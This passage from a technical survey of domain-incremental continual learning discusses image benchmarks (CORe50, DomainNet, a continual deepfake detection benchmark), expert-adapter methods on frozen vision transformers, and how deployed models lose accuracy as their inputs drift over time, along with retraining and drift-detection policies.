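They explain this through the shape of the loss. A sudden switch moves the good weight settings far away and can leave the network stuck in a poor region, whereas a small step moves them only slightly, so gradient descent can follow. Their proof assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped around each good setting, which for a neural network is true at best locally. The blended images are also artificial, since halfway through the change each one is two scrambled images overlaid. Replacing examples gradually is closer to real change, but it keeps old data in training for longer, so part of its benefit may come from replay. Even so, the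 results suggest that permuted MNIST exaggerates how quickly a deployed model would lose plasticity if its inputs changed slowly.

Plasticity tests usually score a network only on its current context, so a network could forget each context as soon as it ended and still get a perfect score. Kumar and colleagues defend scoring a learner by its accuracy on incoming data, because forgetting does harm only if the forgotten material comes back. They studied this with a version of permuted MNIST in which the first reordering returns as every second context, with new ones in between, and the labels are also shuffled. They conclude that a learner can safely forget the reorderings that never return, and even the one that does, provided it relearns that one quickly. When computing power is very limited, forgetting may improve the learner's performance.

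## CORe50, DomainNet and a test with generated images

In many real uses, a new domain looks much like the old ones. Three widely used image benchmarks reproduce this better than permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels of each image. CORe50 contains videos of the same objects in different places, and DomainNet contains the same categories in different artistic styles. In the continual deepfake detection benchmark (CDDB), a model classifies images as real or generated while the generators change.

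| | CORe50 | DomainNet | CDDB, "Hard" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Background, lighting, hand and pose | Style of the picture | Image generator and source of the real images |
| What stays fixed | 50 objects | 345 categories | The labels "real" and "fake" |
| Usual order | Eight sessions, reshuffled for each run | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles, photographs, sketches | GauGAN, BigGAN, WildDeepfake, WhichFaceIsReal, SAN |
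| What the score covers | Three sessions never used for training | New images from all six domains | New images from all five domains |

### Household objects in eleven sessions

The 50 objects in CORe50 belong to ten categories, such as cups, scissors and remote controls. In each session, a person held every object at arm's length and turned it in front of a camera for 15 seconds. The camera recorded 20 frames a second, and the eleven sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, produced 164,866 images. The person sometimes switched hands, and the hand often hides part of the object.

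In the default version, the model has to identify the individual object, such as telling one cup from another. It trains on eight sessions in turn and is then tested on the other three. The designers chose these three to match the training sessions as closely as possible in setting, background complexity and the hand holding the object.

The standard score therefore measures how well a model recognises familiar objects in a new place. It measures forgetting only indirectly, because a model can forget the first session's background without losing accuracy on the test. *CORe50* reports a modest gap between training on one session after another and training on all the sessions so far, provided the experimenter tunes the learning rate carefully and stops training early. Every session shows all 50 objects, which refreshes what the model has learned.

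Some later studies use a different test under the same name. In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) divided the images from all eleven sessions into training, validation and test sets. Consecutive frames are a twentieth of a second apart, so a test image may have a near-copy in the training set. Seven of their nine methods scored above 98%. One of the seven, CODA-Prompt, scored only 81% on the unseen sessions in another study, although that study also made the training data less balanced.

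### The same categories in six styles

DomainNet has about 600,000 images in six domains. An airplane may appear as a photograph, a painting or a few quick pen strokes, but the correct answer is always "airplane". Models usually learn the domains in alphabetical order. After the last domain, the model is tested on new images from all six, and each domain counts equally in the average, so forgetting earlier domains lowers the score.

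The average covers domains that differ greatly in difficulty. In *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, Oh, Kong and Shin (2026) trained a separate set of added weights for each domain. When it used the right set for each image, their method correctly classified 87% of the photographs, 70% of the doodles and 46% of the infographics.

### Real and generated images

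In *A Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) collected fake images from twelve sources and paired each source with real images. For example, fakes from the generator BigGAN are paired with photographs from ImageNet. The images in WildDeepfake and WhichFaceIsReal come from the internet, and nobody knows which generators produced the fakes.

The benchmark has three sequences of domains: Easy has seven, Hard has five and Long has twelve. Most later studies use Hard, whose domains differ greatly in size, from more than 10,000 images for WildDeepfake to 440 for SAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution images.

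Fine-tuning lowered average performance on the Easy sequence. Li, Huang and colleagues started with a detector already trained on fakes from another generator, ProGAN. It averaged 66.7% on the seven domains without further training, but only 60.3% after fine-tuning on each domain in turn, and on most of the earlier domains it then did little better than guessing. Joint training on all seven domains reached 95.2%, so the network was able to handle them all.

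Another of their experiments shows why this problem doesn't require task identity. They trained the DyTox model to identify the exact source of an image, such as "BigGAN fake", and it was right 84% of the time. When they counted any "fake" answer as correct for a fake image, its accuracy at distinguishing real from fake was 96%. Confusing two generators is an error in class-incremental learning but not in domain-incremental learning.

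### Small additions to a frozen network

Most recent methods for these benchmarks start with a pretrained vision transformer. This network cuts an image into patches, often 196, and turns each into a list of 768 numbers called a token. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, exchanging information in each one through a mechanism called attention. An additional token collects a summary of the image for the classifier. The network has about 86 million weights, which the methods described here mostly leave frozen.

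A *prompt* is a small set of learned tokens that joins the image's own tokens. It influences which features the frozen blocks combine, but the operations inside the blocks stay the same. An *adapter* is a small trainable layer that corrects the tokens directly. The version that Oh and colleagues use changes each token u to

u + U g(D n(u)),

where n rescales the token, D compresses its 768 numbers to 32, g is a fixed nonlinear function and U expands the result to 768 numbers again. They place one adapter after each of the last seven blocks. Together, the adapters have 2 × 32 × 768 × 7, or about 344,000, weights for each domain, which is 0.4% of the size of the frozen network.

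Forgetting can still occur if all domains share these additions. CODA-Prompt trains one collection of prompts and one classifier on every domain in turn. In tests by Oh and colleagues, it averaged 71.3% on the DomainNet domains measured just after training on each, but 50.6% after training on the last.

The alternative is to train separate prompts or adapters and a classifier for each domain, then freeze them as a set called an *expert*. *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2022) took this approach with two kinds of pretrained network. S-iPrompts uses a vision transformer. S-liPrompts uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and learns one prompt for the image and another for the class names. Training on a new domain can't damage an old expert, but the model has to select which expert to use.

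### Guessing the domain at test time

Test images in these benchmarks come without domain labels, so the method has to predict each image's domain to choose an expert. If the labels were given, choosing the expert would be easy and the problem would be task-incremental.

Wang and colleagues pass the training images of each domain through the frozen network, sort the resulting features into five clusters and store the centre of each cluster. At test time, they find the stored centre closest to the new image and use the expert for that domain. Oh and colleagues store one average μ(e) for each domain e, along with a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within domains. For an image with features z, they choose the domain with the smallest value of

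(z − μ(e))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(e)).

Momeni and Liu's classifier uses the same kind of distance, but measures it to class averages instead of domain averages. Neither method trains a network to make the guess. *Time to Fake It* (2026), a study of unfairness in deepfake detection, describes two methods that do. PINA trains a predictor with shuffled image patches, presumably so that it relies more on style than on the objects shown. SOYO combines features from early and late layers of the network.

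Domain-incremental learning only requires the mapping X → Y, from an image to an answer, so it doesn't require task identity. Methods with separate experts use task identity anyway, because they first learn X → C, from an image to its domain, and then X × C → Y, from the image and its domain to an answer.

Guessing the context first can work because all the experts choose among the same answers. If a sketch of a dog goes to the clipart expert, that expert may still answer "dog". In class-incremental learning, each expert knows different classes, so a wrong guess about the context also makes the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason their approach had unappealing results in class-incremental learning.

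Guessing also takes extra computation. The method of Oh and colleagues runs the network once to choose the expert and again to classify the image, which takes about twice as many operations as a single pass. Storage grows with each new domain.

These methods also need to know during training when a new domain begins. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *LargeMonitor*. Their system compares the frozen features of each new batch with those of recent images and adds up any unusual drops in similarity. When the total passes a threshold, the system sends a few of the least familiar images to a model that handles both images and text. That model classifies the change as new classes, a new domain, damaged images or only noise, so that the learner can respond accordingly.

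### When the guess is wrong

The accuracy lost through wrong guesses is roughly the share of images sent to the wrong expert, multiplied by how much less accurate that expert is on them. Oh and colleagues measured this by running every expert on every test image. They compared several sets of experts, including their own, and the last column shows the largest loss among these sets. OfficeHome is a smaller dataset similar to DomainNet, with 65 categories in four styles.

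| Benchmark | Images sent to the wrong expert | Largest loss in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 11.9% | 2.6 points |
| OfficeHome | 16.2% | 1.2 points |
| CDDB-Hard | 3.6% | 1.8 points |

On DomainNet, wrong domain guesses for 11.9% of the images lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points, so accuracy on those images fell by about 22 points. Experts from other domains were typically 30 to 40 points less accurate than the right one, so the wrongly guessed domains probably tended to be similar to the correct ones.

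On CDDB-Hard, S-liPrompts averaged 92.7% accuracy across domains when Wang and colleagues supplied the domain, 88.7% when the model had to infer it, and 80.1% when they picked the expert at random. Most of the four-point loss from inferring the domain came from SAN, the smallest domain, where accuracy fell from 85.6% to 68.9%. When every test image counts equally, the loss is only one point, so an average over all images can hide a serious problem in a small domain.

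Starting each new expert from a copy of the previous one makes wrong domain guesses less harmful. In Oh and colleagues' tests, later experts trained this way averaged 82.1% accuracy on earlier CDDB-Hard domains, compared with 59.4% for experts trained independently and 50% for random guessing between real and fake. The change added at most 0.6 points to overall accuracy when the domain guesses were good, but between 1.7 and 4.4 points when the guessing step was built from only two images per domain.

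In the standard CORe50 test, every guess about which session an image came from is wrong, because the test sessions have no experts of their own. This did little harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where S-iPrompts scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% for joint training. In *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same method on sessions in which the most common object had 50 or 100 times as many images as the rarest, and it scored only 65.8%. A frozen network with a simple classifier did slightly better, at 67.2%. The chosen expert had probably seen too few images of some objects, and it couldn't draw on what the other experts had learned.

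### Results from 2025 and 2026

Oh and colleagues make the broadest comparison, training twelve earlier methods on the same frozen network. The table shows some of the final accuracies in per cent. Lamarck, their own method, combines prompts, adapters and copying from the previous expert.

| Method | DomainNet | OfficeHome | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on the frozen network, joint training | 64.1 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
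| CODA-Prompt, shared prompts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| S-iPrompts, separate prompts | 65.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| SOYO, separate prompts and adapters | 69.9 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Lamarck | 69.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 |

Lamarck scored higher than the jointly trained classifier on all three benchmarks, but Lamarck could adjust the features for each domain, while the joint version trained only a simple classifier on fixed features. The result therefore doesn't show that learning in stages is better than learning from all the data together.

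Joint training of the prompts is not a strict upper limit on performance. On DomainNet, S-liPrompts scored 67.8% with separate prompts for each domain and 64.1% with joint training. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training couldn't handle such large differences between domains. On CDDB-Hard, joint training did better than separate prompts, reaching 91.9%.

#### Uneven numbers of images per class

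In July 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues studied training data in which some classes have far fewer images than others and the imbalance differs between domains. A model may then have to learn a class mainly from a later domain and apply that knowledge to earlier ones. Separate experts prevent this sharing.

The DCE method trains three small networks for each domain on top of a frozen vision transformer. The first uses the ordinary loss. The second adds log p(k) to the score for each class k during training, where p(k) is the share of training images in that class. If one class has ten times as many images as another, this raises its score by log 10 ≈ 2.3 relative to the other, so the network learns less of a bias towards the larger class. The adjustment is removed at test time. The third network doubles the adjustment, which favours rare classes.

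A selector then sets how much weight each network's answer gets, including the networks from earlier domains. DCE stores the average and spread of the features for each class in each domain. It uses these statistics to create artificial examples, the same number for each class, and trains the selector on them.

The table shows results in per cent on DomainNet, averaged over five orders of the domains. Common classes have more than 100 training images in a domain, and rare classes have fewer than 20.

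| Method | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network with class averages | 40.6 | 41.5 | 30.8 |
| L2P, shared prompts | 45.2 | 46.7 | 37.3 |
| S-iPrompts, separate prompts | 57.9 | 61.3 | 31.5 |
| DCE | 63.5 | 65.2 | 50.8 |

S-iPrompts did much better than L2P overall but worse on rare classes, which fits the idea that separate prompts prevent useful sharing. DCE also beat the frozen network with class averages, by 84.8% to 67.2% on CORe50 and 71.8% to 64.1% on CDDB-Hard. Li, Zhou and colleagues don't report a fine-tuning baseline or joint training, so these results don't show how much learning in stages reduced accuracy.

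The order of domains mattered much more on CDDB-Hard than on DomainNet. DCE's final accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 76.1% across the five orders of CDDB-Hard, but only from 63.0% to 64.2% on DomainNet.

#### Expert adapters for vision-language models

*DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) adds small experts to a frozen CLIP network. For each new dataset, it trains a router, a small network that determines how to combine the experts. It adds an expert when training becomes unstable for a heavily used one, and removes experts that contribute little. At test time, it estimates which dataset an image comes from. If the image isn't similar enough to any of them, it uses the original CLIP network. S-Prompts has no such fallback for unfamiliar inputs.

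After training on eleven datasets in turn, the method averaged 89.0%. CLIP scored 65.3% without training on them, and fine-tuning a separate copy for each dataset gave 89.2%. The main comparison includes neither a single network fine-tuned on all the datasets in sequence nor joint training. The datasets have different labels, such as types of aircraft and species of flower, so these scores don't show how well the method handles new domains with the same labels.

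Kong and colleagues tested an earlier method of this type, MoE-Adapters, on domain-incremental problems. On CDDB-Hard, its 81.4% accuracy was the highest of the nine methods they compared. On DomainNet it reached 63.6%, but accuracy on earlier domains fell by an average of 17.9 points from its peak, so a system with frozen experts can still forget if its other parts keep changing.

#### Preserving representations that drift

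Kong and colleagues' own method, from November 2026, keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains a small encoder on top of it, which all domains share. It assigns each image to the class whose average features are most similar to the image's, without guessing the domain. Training on a new domain can cause forgetting because it changes how the shared encoder represents images from old domains.

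To detect such changes without storing old images, the method keeps two averages for each class in each domain. One summarises the parts of the image that receive the most attention, usually the object, and the other gives more weight to the rest, such as the background. A small predictor learns to estimate the object's features from the background's. Later, the method feeds the stored background average through the current encoder and predictor and compares the result r with an anchor a, the position of the class before training on the new domain began:

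drift = 1 − cos(r, a).

The drift is 0 if r and a have the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method penalises drift most strongly where it is largest and gives domains with high drift less influence on the class averages.

It scored 61.8% on DomainNet, with 4.0 points of forgetting, and 79.4% on CDDB-Hard, with 6.7 points. Without the penalty on drift, forgetting on DomainNet rose to 14.5 points and accuracy fell to 58.2%. DUCT, which fine-tunes the pretrained network itself, scored higher on DomainNet, at 66.4%, but on CDDB-Hard it scored 71.2% with 39 points of forgetting. Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network on the DomainNet domains one after another and found that forgetting varied substantially between domains. They did not include this baseline, joint training, or a frozen network with a simple classifier in their comparison of final accuracies.

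Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the same researchers produced them. The two November 2026 papers share all three authors, yet SOYO scored 69.9% on DomainNet in one and 51.2% in the other. The papers used different pretrained networks and divided the images differently.

### Does pretraining remove forgetting or hide it?

Pretraining alone doesn't remove forgetting. CODA-Prompt lost about 21 points on DomainNet even with the pretrained network frozen, and DUCT lost even more on CDDB-Hard. In Li, Huang and colleagues' Easy sequence, a pretrained transformer averaged 83.5% before fine-tuning and 60.6% afterwards. The reliable protection is to freeze the weights and keep each domain's additions separate. Pretraining makes this practical because the frozen features are good enough that each domain needs only small additions.

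DIDD, another method in Kong and colleagues' comparison, lost only 1.7 points on CDDB-Hard, but it had learned little in the first place, as its final accuracy was 54.5%, barely better than guessing. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, a frozen network with class averages scored 40.6% on DomainNet, so about 23 points of DCE's 63.5% came from the additional training. On CDDB-Hard, DCE gained only about 8 points over the frozen network.

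Much of the accuracy on CORe50 also comes from pretraining. In the original 2017 tests, a network trained from scratch on all eight training sessions together reached 38.1% accuracy. A frozen network pretrained on ImageNet reached 59.0% with a simple classifier, and fine-tuning that network raised accuracy to 69.1%. About two-thirds of the improvement over training from scratch therefore came without changing the pretrained weights.

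The pretraining data may resemble some test domains or even contain some of the same images. Oh and colleagues' network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. On DomainNet's photographs, their experts scored 87.2% with or without adapters, whereas on doodles the adapters raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.8%. The network was evidently much better prepared for photographs. Familiarity with a domain could make forgetting look milder than it would be for a domain new to the model, because the model has less to learn.

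CDDB is more directly connected to the pretraining data. The real images in its BigGAN domain come from ImageNet, so pretraining on ImageNet may have included some of the test photographs. The effect on the scores is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain all of the high accuracy. Lamarck's experts scored 99.3% on BigGAN and 99.6% on the GauGAN domain, whose real images come from a different collection, COCO.

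The concern is harder to settle for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A collection that large probably includes many sketches, paintings and clipart images, so DomainNet's styles may not be new to CLIP. A cleaner test would use a network whose training data excludes the benchmark's images, or a domain that appeared only after pretraining, such as the output of a new image generator.

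## How deployed models decline as their inputs change

Companies usually fix a model's possible answers before deploying it. A bank's fraud model answers "fraud" or "not fraud" because the bank's other software either blocks a payment or lets it through. A hospital's coding system picks from an official list of diagnosis codes. Changing the possible answers means changing forms and other programs, so it happens rarely and on a known date. The inputs are much harder to control. New customers join, a supplier replaces the cameras, the company opens in another country, and people's habits change. When the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, the shift is domain-incremental. The inputs usually arrive without a label identifying their domain.

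New kinds of things can also appear without changing a model's list of answers. If a bank's model only answers "fraud" or "not fraud", a new kind of scam is a new domain, even though the bank's investigators would call it a new class. If the bank wants the model to name the type of scam, the new scam makes the problem class-incremental.

Some deployments bring new classes, as when a shop adds products to an automatic checkout or a health authority creates a code for a new disease. Others are task-incremental. For example, the user of a translation app chooses the languages, and a factory's inspection system can read from the schedule which product is on the line.

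The date is of limited use when a model has no training data from the current year. This makes change over time an odd case, because a deployed system nearly always has the date, which would seem to make the problem task-incremental.

It's hard to say how often each scenario occurs. Van de Ven and colleagues give everyday examples of all three but don't estimate how common they are. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) reports that research concentrates on class-incremental learning, but that reflects researchers' choices rather than what happens in deployment. One small piece of evidence comes from a dataset of news headlines with 41 categories, of which *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) kept only the 11 that appeared in every year from 2012 to 2018. A system that had to use all the categories would probably have met new classes as well as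 new domains. The argument that domain shift is common therefore rests mainly on how companies build products.

### How much accuracy falls

Wild-Time is a benchmark of five datasets and six prediction problems in which every example has a date. Its main test trains a model on earlier years and evaluates it on later ones. The table shows results for ordinary training, which shuffles all the training years together. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except in the row for deaths in hospital, which gives AUC. This is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 50.

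| Problem | Training years | Test years | New examples from training years | Examples from test years | Test years, after adding training data from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
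| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Category of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The drop ranges from 4 to 18.5 points and averages 11.5. The last column shows results from a test of whether the later examples are harder. In five of the six problems, adding training data from the test years recovered most or all of the loss, which suggests that the main cause was outdated training data. For hospital readmission, the added data lowered accuracy further, so the outcome may have become harder to predict. The recovery in the other problems may be overstated, because the description of the experiment suggests that the added data included many of the test examples.

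Wild-Time shows how large a drop can be, but not how large it typically is, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets with a substantial drop and chose the dividing date that produced the largest gap in each. They left out a dataset on predicting rain and snow because its results barely changed when they added training data from the test period (46.1% without it, 47.6% with it). The decline also isn't always steady. Models trained on the older portraits did better on those from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

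#### Ageing models and harder data

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes by comparing an old model with a fresh one. If A(t,τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model trained in year t, they calculate

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ).

A ratio of 0.9 means that the old model keeps 90% of the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test year. One yearbook model, trained on portraits from around 1970, scored 99% on portraits from its own time and 77% on later ones. Its ratio was about 0.90, so models trained on portraits from those later years would have averaged roughly 77 / 0.90 = 86%. By this estimate, 13 of the 22 lost points came from the later portraits being harder to classify and 9 from the model's age.

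However, the fresh model isn't a true upper limit. It can also do poorly because one year supplies too few examples, and this method would wrongly attribute the poor result to harder data.

The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how long a model stays usable. On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues counted a model as usable while it kept at least 60% of a fresh model's accuracy. Models that they fine-tuned year by year stayed usable for 5.1 years on average. This standard is lenient, since the models started at only about 32% accuracy. They also tested each model over no more than six years.

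#### Decline in simpler models

Models other than neural networks also get worse over time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types, including linear regression and random forests (which average many decision trees). Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 stocks. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, then tested it after a random delay. They divided the error after the delay by the error at deployment, so a result of 2 means the error had doubled.

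"Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models" reports decline in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset it tested. Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, a change that a manager who checks only the average would miss. The 91% doesn't measure how serious the decline was, and the combinations aren't independent, since 60 of them involve delays at American airports. All the models predicted numbers, so the figure may not apply to classifiers.

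Vela and colleagues argue that model ageing is separate from drift in the data. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, and on one, a neural network failed while linear regression stayed accurate. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not that a model can age without any change in the data. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs or the right answers change. Even if waiting times or prices change smoothly, their relation to the inputs may still change.

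The most accurate models can also lose the most accuracy when their inputs change. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained 21 image models on yearbook portraits up to various dates and tested them on both earlier and later portraits. The best convolutional networks scored 92.8% on the period they had just trained on and about 79% on future years, a loss of nearly 14 points. A small network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours lost only 7 points, from 69% to 62%. Frozen pretrained networks lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that convolutional networks learn fine details specific to a period, such as hairstyles. The convolutional networks would still be a better choice than the small one because they remained more accurate on future years. The types of network also differed in size, which may account for part of the pattern.

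### Past domains and the next domain

Continual learning aims to keep a model accurate on the domains it has already trained on and to help it do well on the next one. These aims are easy to confuse, and backward transfer measures only the first.

Suppose two models have trained on data from years 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Model A used plain fine-tuning, and model B had strong protection against forgetting. These are invented accuracies:

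| Model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average of past years | Year 4 (not yet seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

B is better by 8 points on past years, while A is better by 4 points on the next one. The right choice depends on the share r of future inputs that resemble the past years. A's expected accuracy is 0.80r + 0.88(1 − r), and B's is 0.88r + 0.84(1 − r). The two are equal when 0.08r = 0.04(1 − r), or r = 1/3. B is the better choice if more than a third of the inputs will come from the old domains.

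The value of r is high for a company that adds new sites while keeping its old ones, and close to zero for a model that classifies this year's school portraits, because nobody will submit photographs from 1950. Seasonal changes fall in between. When Vela and colleagues trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year, its error varied more with the seasons and peaked higher.

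Wild-Time's main test scores only the second aim. Its results show whether methods against forgetting help with data from the future:

| Problem | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning year by year | EWC | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.1 |
| Return to hospital | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
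| News headlines | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Research papers | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

Compared with ordinary training, EWC and A-GEM did better on some problems and much worse on others. Plain fine-tuning showed nearly the same pattern. On research papers, all three sequential methods beat ordinary training by more than four points, probably because they train on the most recent years last. Fine-tuning has no protection against forgetting, so such protection can't explain the shared gain. EWC's only clear lead over fine-tuning was 4 points on predicting hospital readmission, where even ordinary training varied by about 3 points between runs.

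The test may understate how well EWC can work. Yao and colleagues set the strength of its penalty to 0.5 for most problems, whereas van de Ven and Tolias had needed far larger values on Split MNIST. If the penalty was too weak to have much effect, EWC would behave much like fine-tuning, as it did here.

Iovine and colleagues reran several of these methods with yearly updates and again found little benefit from them. On portraits from later years, fine-tuning averaged 92.4%, EWC 92.6% and A-GEM 87.2%. Fine-tuning's accuracy fell about 3 points from the current year to later years, compared with 18.5 points for ordinary training in the fixed test. The two tests differ in other ways, but this suggests that updating frequently matters more than the method used to update.

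### Freezing, retraining and updating

An operator whose model is losing accuracy can leave it frozen, retrain it on all the data, update it on new data while replaying some old data, or keep several models. Recalibration is a partial fix that takes less work. It adjusts a model's probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases. If a lender finds that 15% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 10% actually default, recalibration raises their predicted risk to 15%.

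*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared some of these choices on 1.35 million American loans. Its model, a set of decision trees, first trained on loans issued before 2010 and then predicted defaults on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

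| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model frozen | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Act only when alarms go off | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Recalibration improved the model's predicted probabilities but not its ranking. The alarm policy triggered one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years and achieved 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, so a few well-timed interventions may be enough.

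Rahman and Tabassum assumed, rather than measured, that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration 1. At those rates, the alarm policy's three actions cost 7 units, so the total of 12 probably includes the initial training. They chose the alarm thresholds using results from the whole period, which a lender in 2010 couldn't have done. They also assumed that the previous year's outcomes were already known, although many borrowers default years after taking out a loan.

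#### Storage and computing

The loan study didn't test replay or retraining on all past data, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much computation each needs. Suppose a million new examples arrive each month, and training passes through its data once. Retraining from scratch every month on all the data so far processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 million examples in the first year. Updating on new data alone processes 12 million. Replaying one stored example for each new one, from the second month on, brings that to 23 million. After k months, retraining has processed k(k + 1)/2 million examples, so the gap keeps growing. After five years, the totals are 1,830 million for retraining and 119 million for updating with replay.

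Storing the data is often cheap by comparison. The 1.35 million loans, with ten inputs each at 8 bytes per value, take up about 108 megabytes. The 141,696 satellite images in Wild-Time's source dataset, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, would take up about 21 gigabytes without compression, which fits on a memory stick. Many benchmarks let a method keep only a few old examples, but an operator with data like this could keep all of them. For such operators, a more useful test would give every method all the past data and limit the computing time. Storage can be expensive, however, for a fleet of vehicles that records video all day.

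Bagus and colleagues note that, without constraints, keeping every example and retraining whenever a decision is needed would solve any continual-learning problem. The constraints they list include memory, computing and privacy. Even if storage is cheap, an operator may have to delete data because a customer's contract ends, a retention period expires, or someone uses a legal right to have their personal data erased. Patient records are often subject to stricter rules. If all the data from an old domain must be deleted, neither full retraining nor replay of real examples can preserve the model's performance there. The operator then needs a method that works without old examples, such as LwF or a frozen set of weights for each domain.

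The need to delete data can also be a reason to retrain. If one customer withdraws their data, a lender that has kept everyone else's can train a new model without it. If the lender has instead updated the same model for years, its weights may still carry traces of that customer's records after the records are deleted. The case for continual learning is therefore strongest when whole sets of data expire but the operator is allowed to keep what the model learned from them.

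Keeping a separate model for each country or factory works well, but it doesn't help with next year's data, for which no model exists yet.

Operators also have to decide how much old data to use. More history covers more seasons and rare events, but it also includes outdated examples. In Wild-Time, training on all the past years together did 10 points better than year-by-year fine-tuning on satellite images but 4 points worse on research papers, so an operator has to test both. According to *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying shifts in datasets, the usual random split into training and test data can make a model look too robust because it mixes old and recent examples. Testing on the latest months gives a more realistic estimate.

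### Detecting a shift without labels

The most direct way to notice a decline is to compare a model's answers with the correct answers, but the correct answers often arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. Many monitoring systems therefore look for changes in the inputs.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common measure of change in a single numerical input, such as the size of a loan. It is the largest difference between two periods in the share of values below any given point. If 30% of last year's borrowers and 45% of this year's asked for less than $10,000, the statistic is at least 0.15. Rahman and Tabassum averaged it over the numerical inputs and combined the average with a similar measure for categories such as the borrower's state.

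Images need a different approach, because single pixels mean little. LargeMonitor, the June 2026 system by Yuan and colleagues, compares the frozen features of new and recent images and keeps a running total, S(t), of drops in similarity:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + m − C(t) − κs).

Here C(t) is the similarity of batch t, m is the median similarity, s measures how much similarity normally varies, and κ sets how large a drop the system ignores, as a multiple of s. The alarm goes off when S(t) exceeds a threshold, which is also a multiple of s. Suppose m is 0.90, s is 0.02, κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 4s = 0.08. If similarity falls to 0.86, each batch adds 0.90 − 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.03, so one such batch doesn't set off the alarm, but three in a row do. If similarity settles at 0.89, each batch adds nothing, and the alarm never goes off.

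The kind of shift that deployment often brings can be hard to detect. On CORe50, where the objects stay the same and the surroundings change, only the largest of four frozen networks, with 6.7 billion weights, detected every change of session without delay. The smallest, with 21 million, did not, although it worked well on several benchmarks where new classes arrived. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller networks struggle to detect very gradual shifts. Since the system compares new images with recent ones, it could also come to treat a slow enough change as normal.

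After an alarm, the learner's response depends on the type of shift that LargeMonitor identifies. For new classes, the learner trains more intensively. For a new domain, it makes a more moderate change and adjusts its features. It leaves about half of any damaged images out of its memory. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a sequence of ten stages that mixed all three kinds of shift. Average accuracy during training rose from 80.5% to 82.1%, but final accuracy barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.2%. They list diagnosis accuracy as a measure but report only an example of a correct diagnosis. They also call the adapted version an "oracle" at one point, so it may have received the true type of shift instead of LargeMonitor's diagnosis.

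Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss pure concept shift, because the mix of inputs stays the same. For example, a bank might start counting as fraud a type of disputed payment that it used to accept. The payments look the same as before, but the model now misclassifies them.

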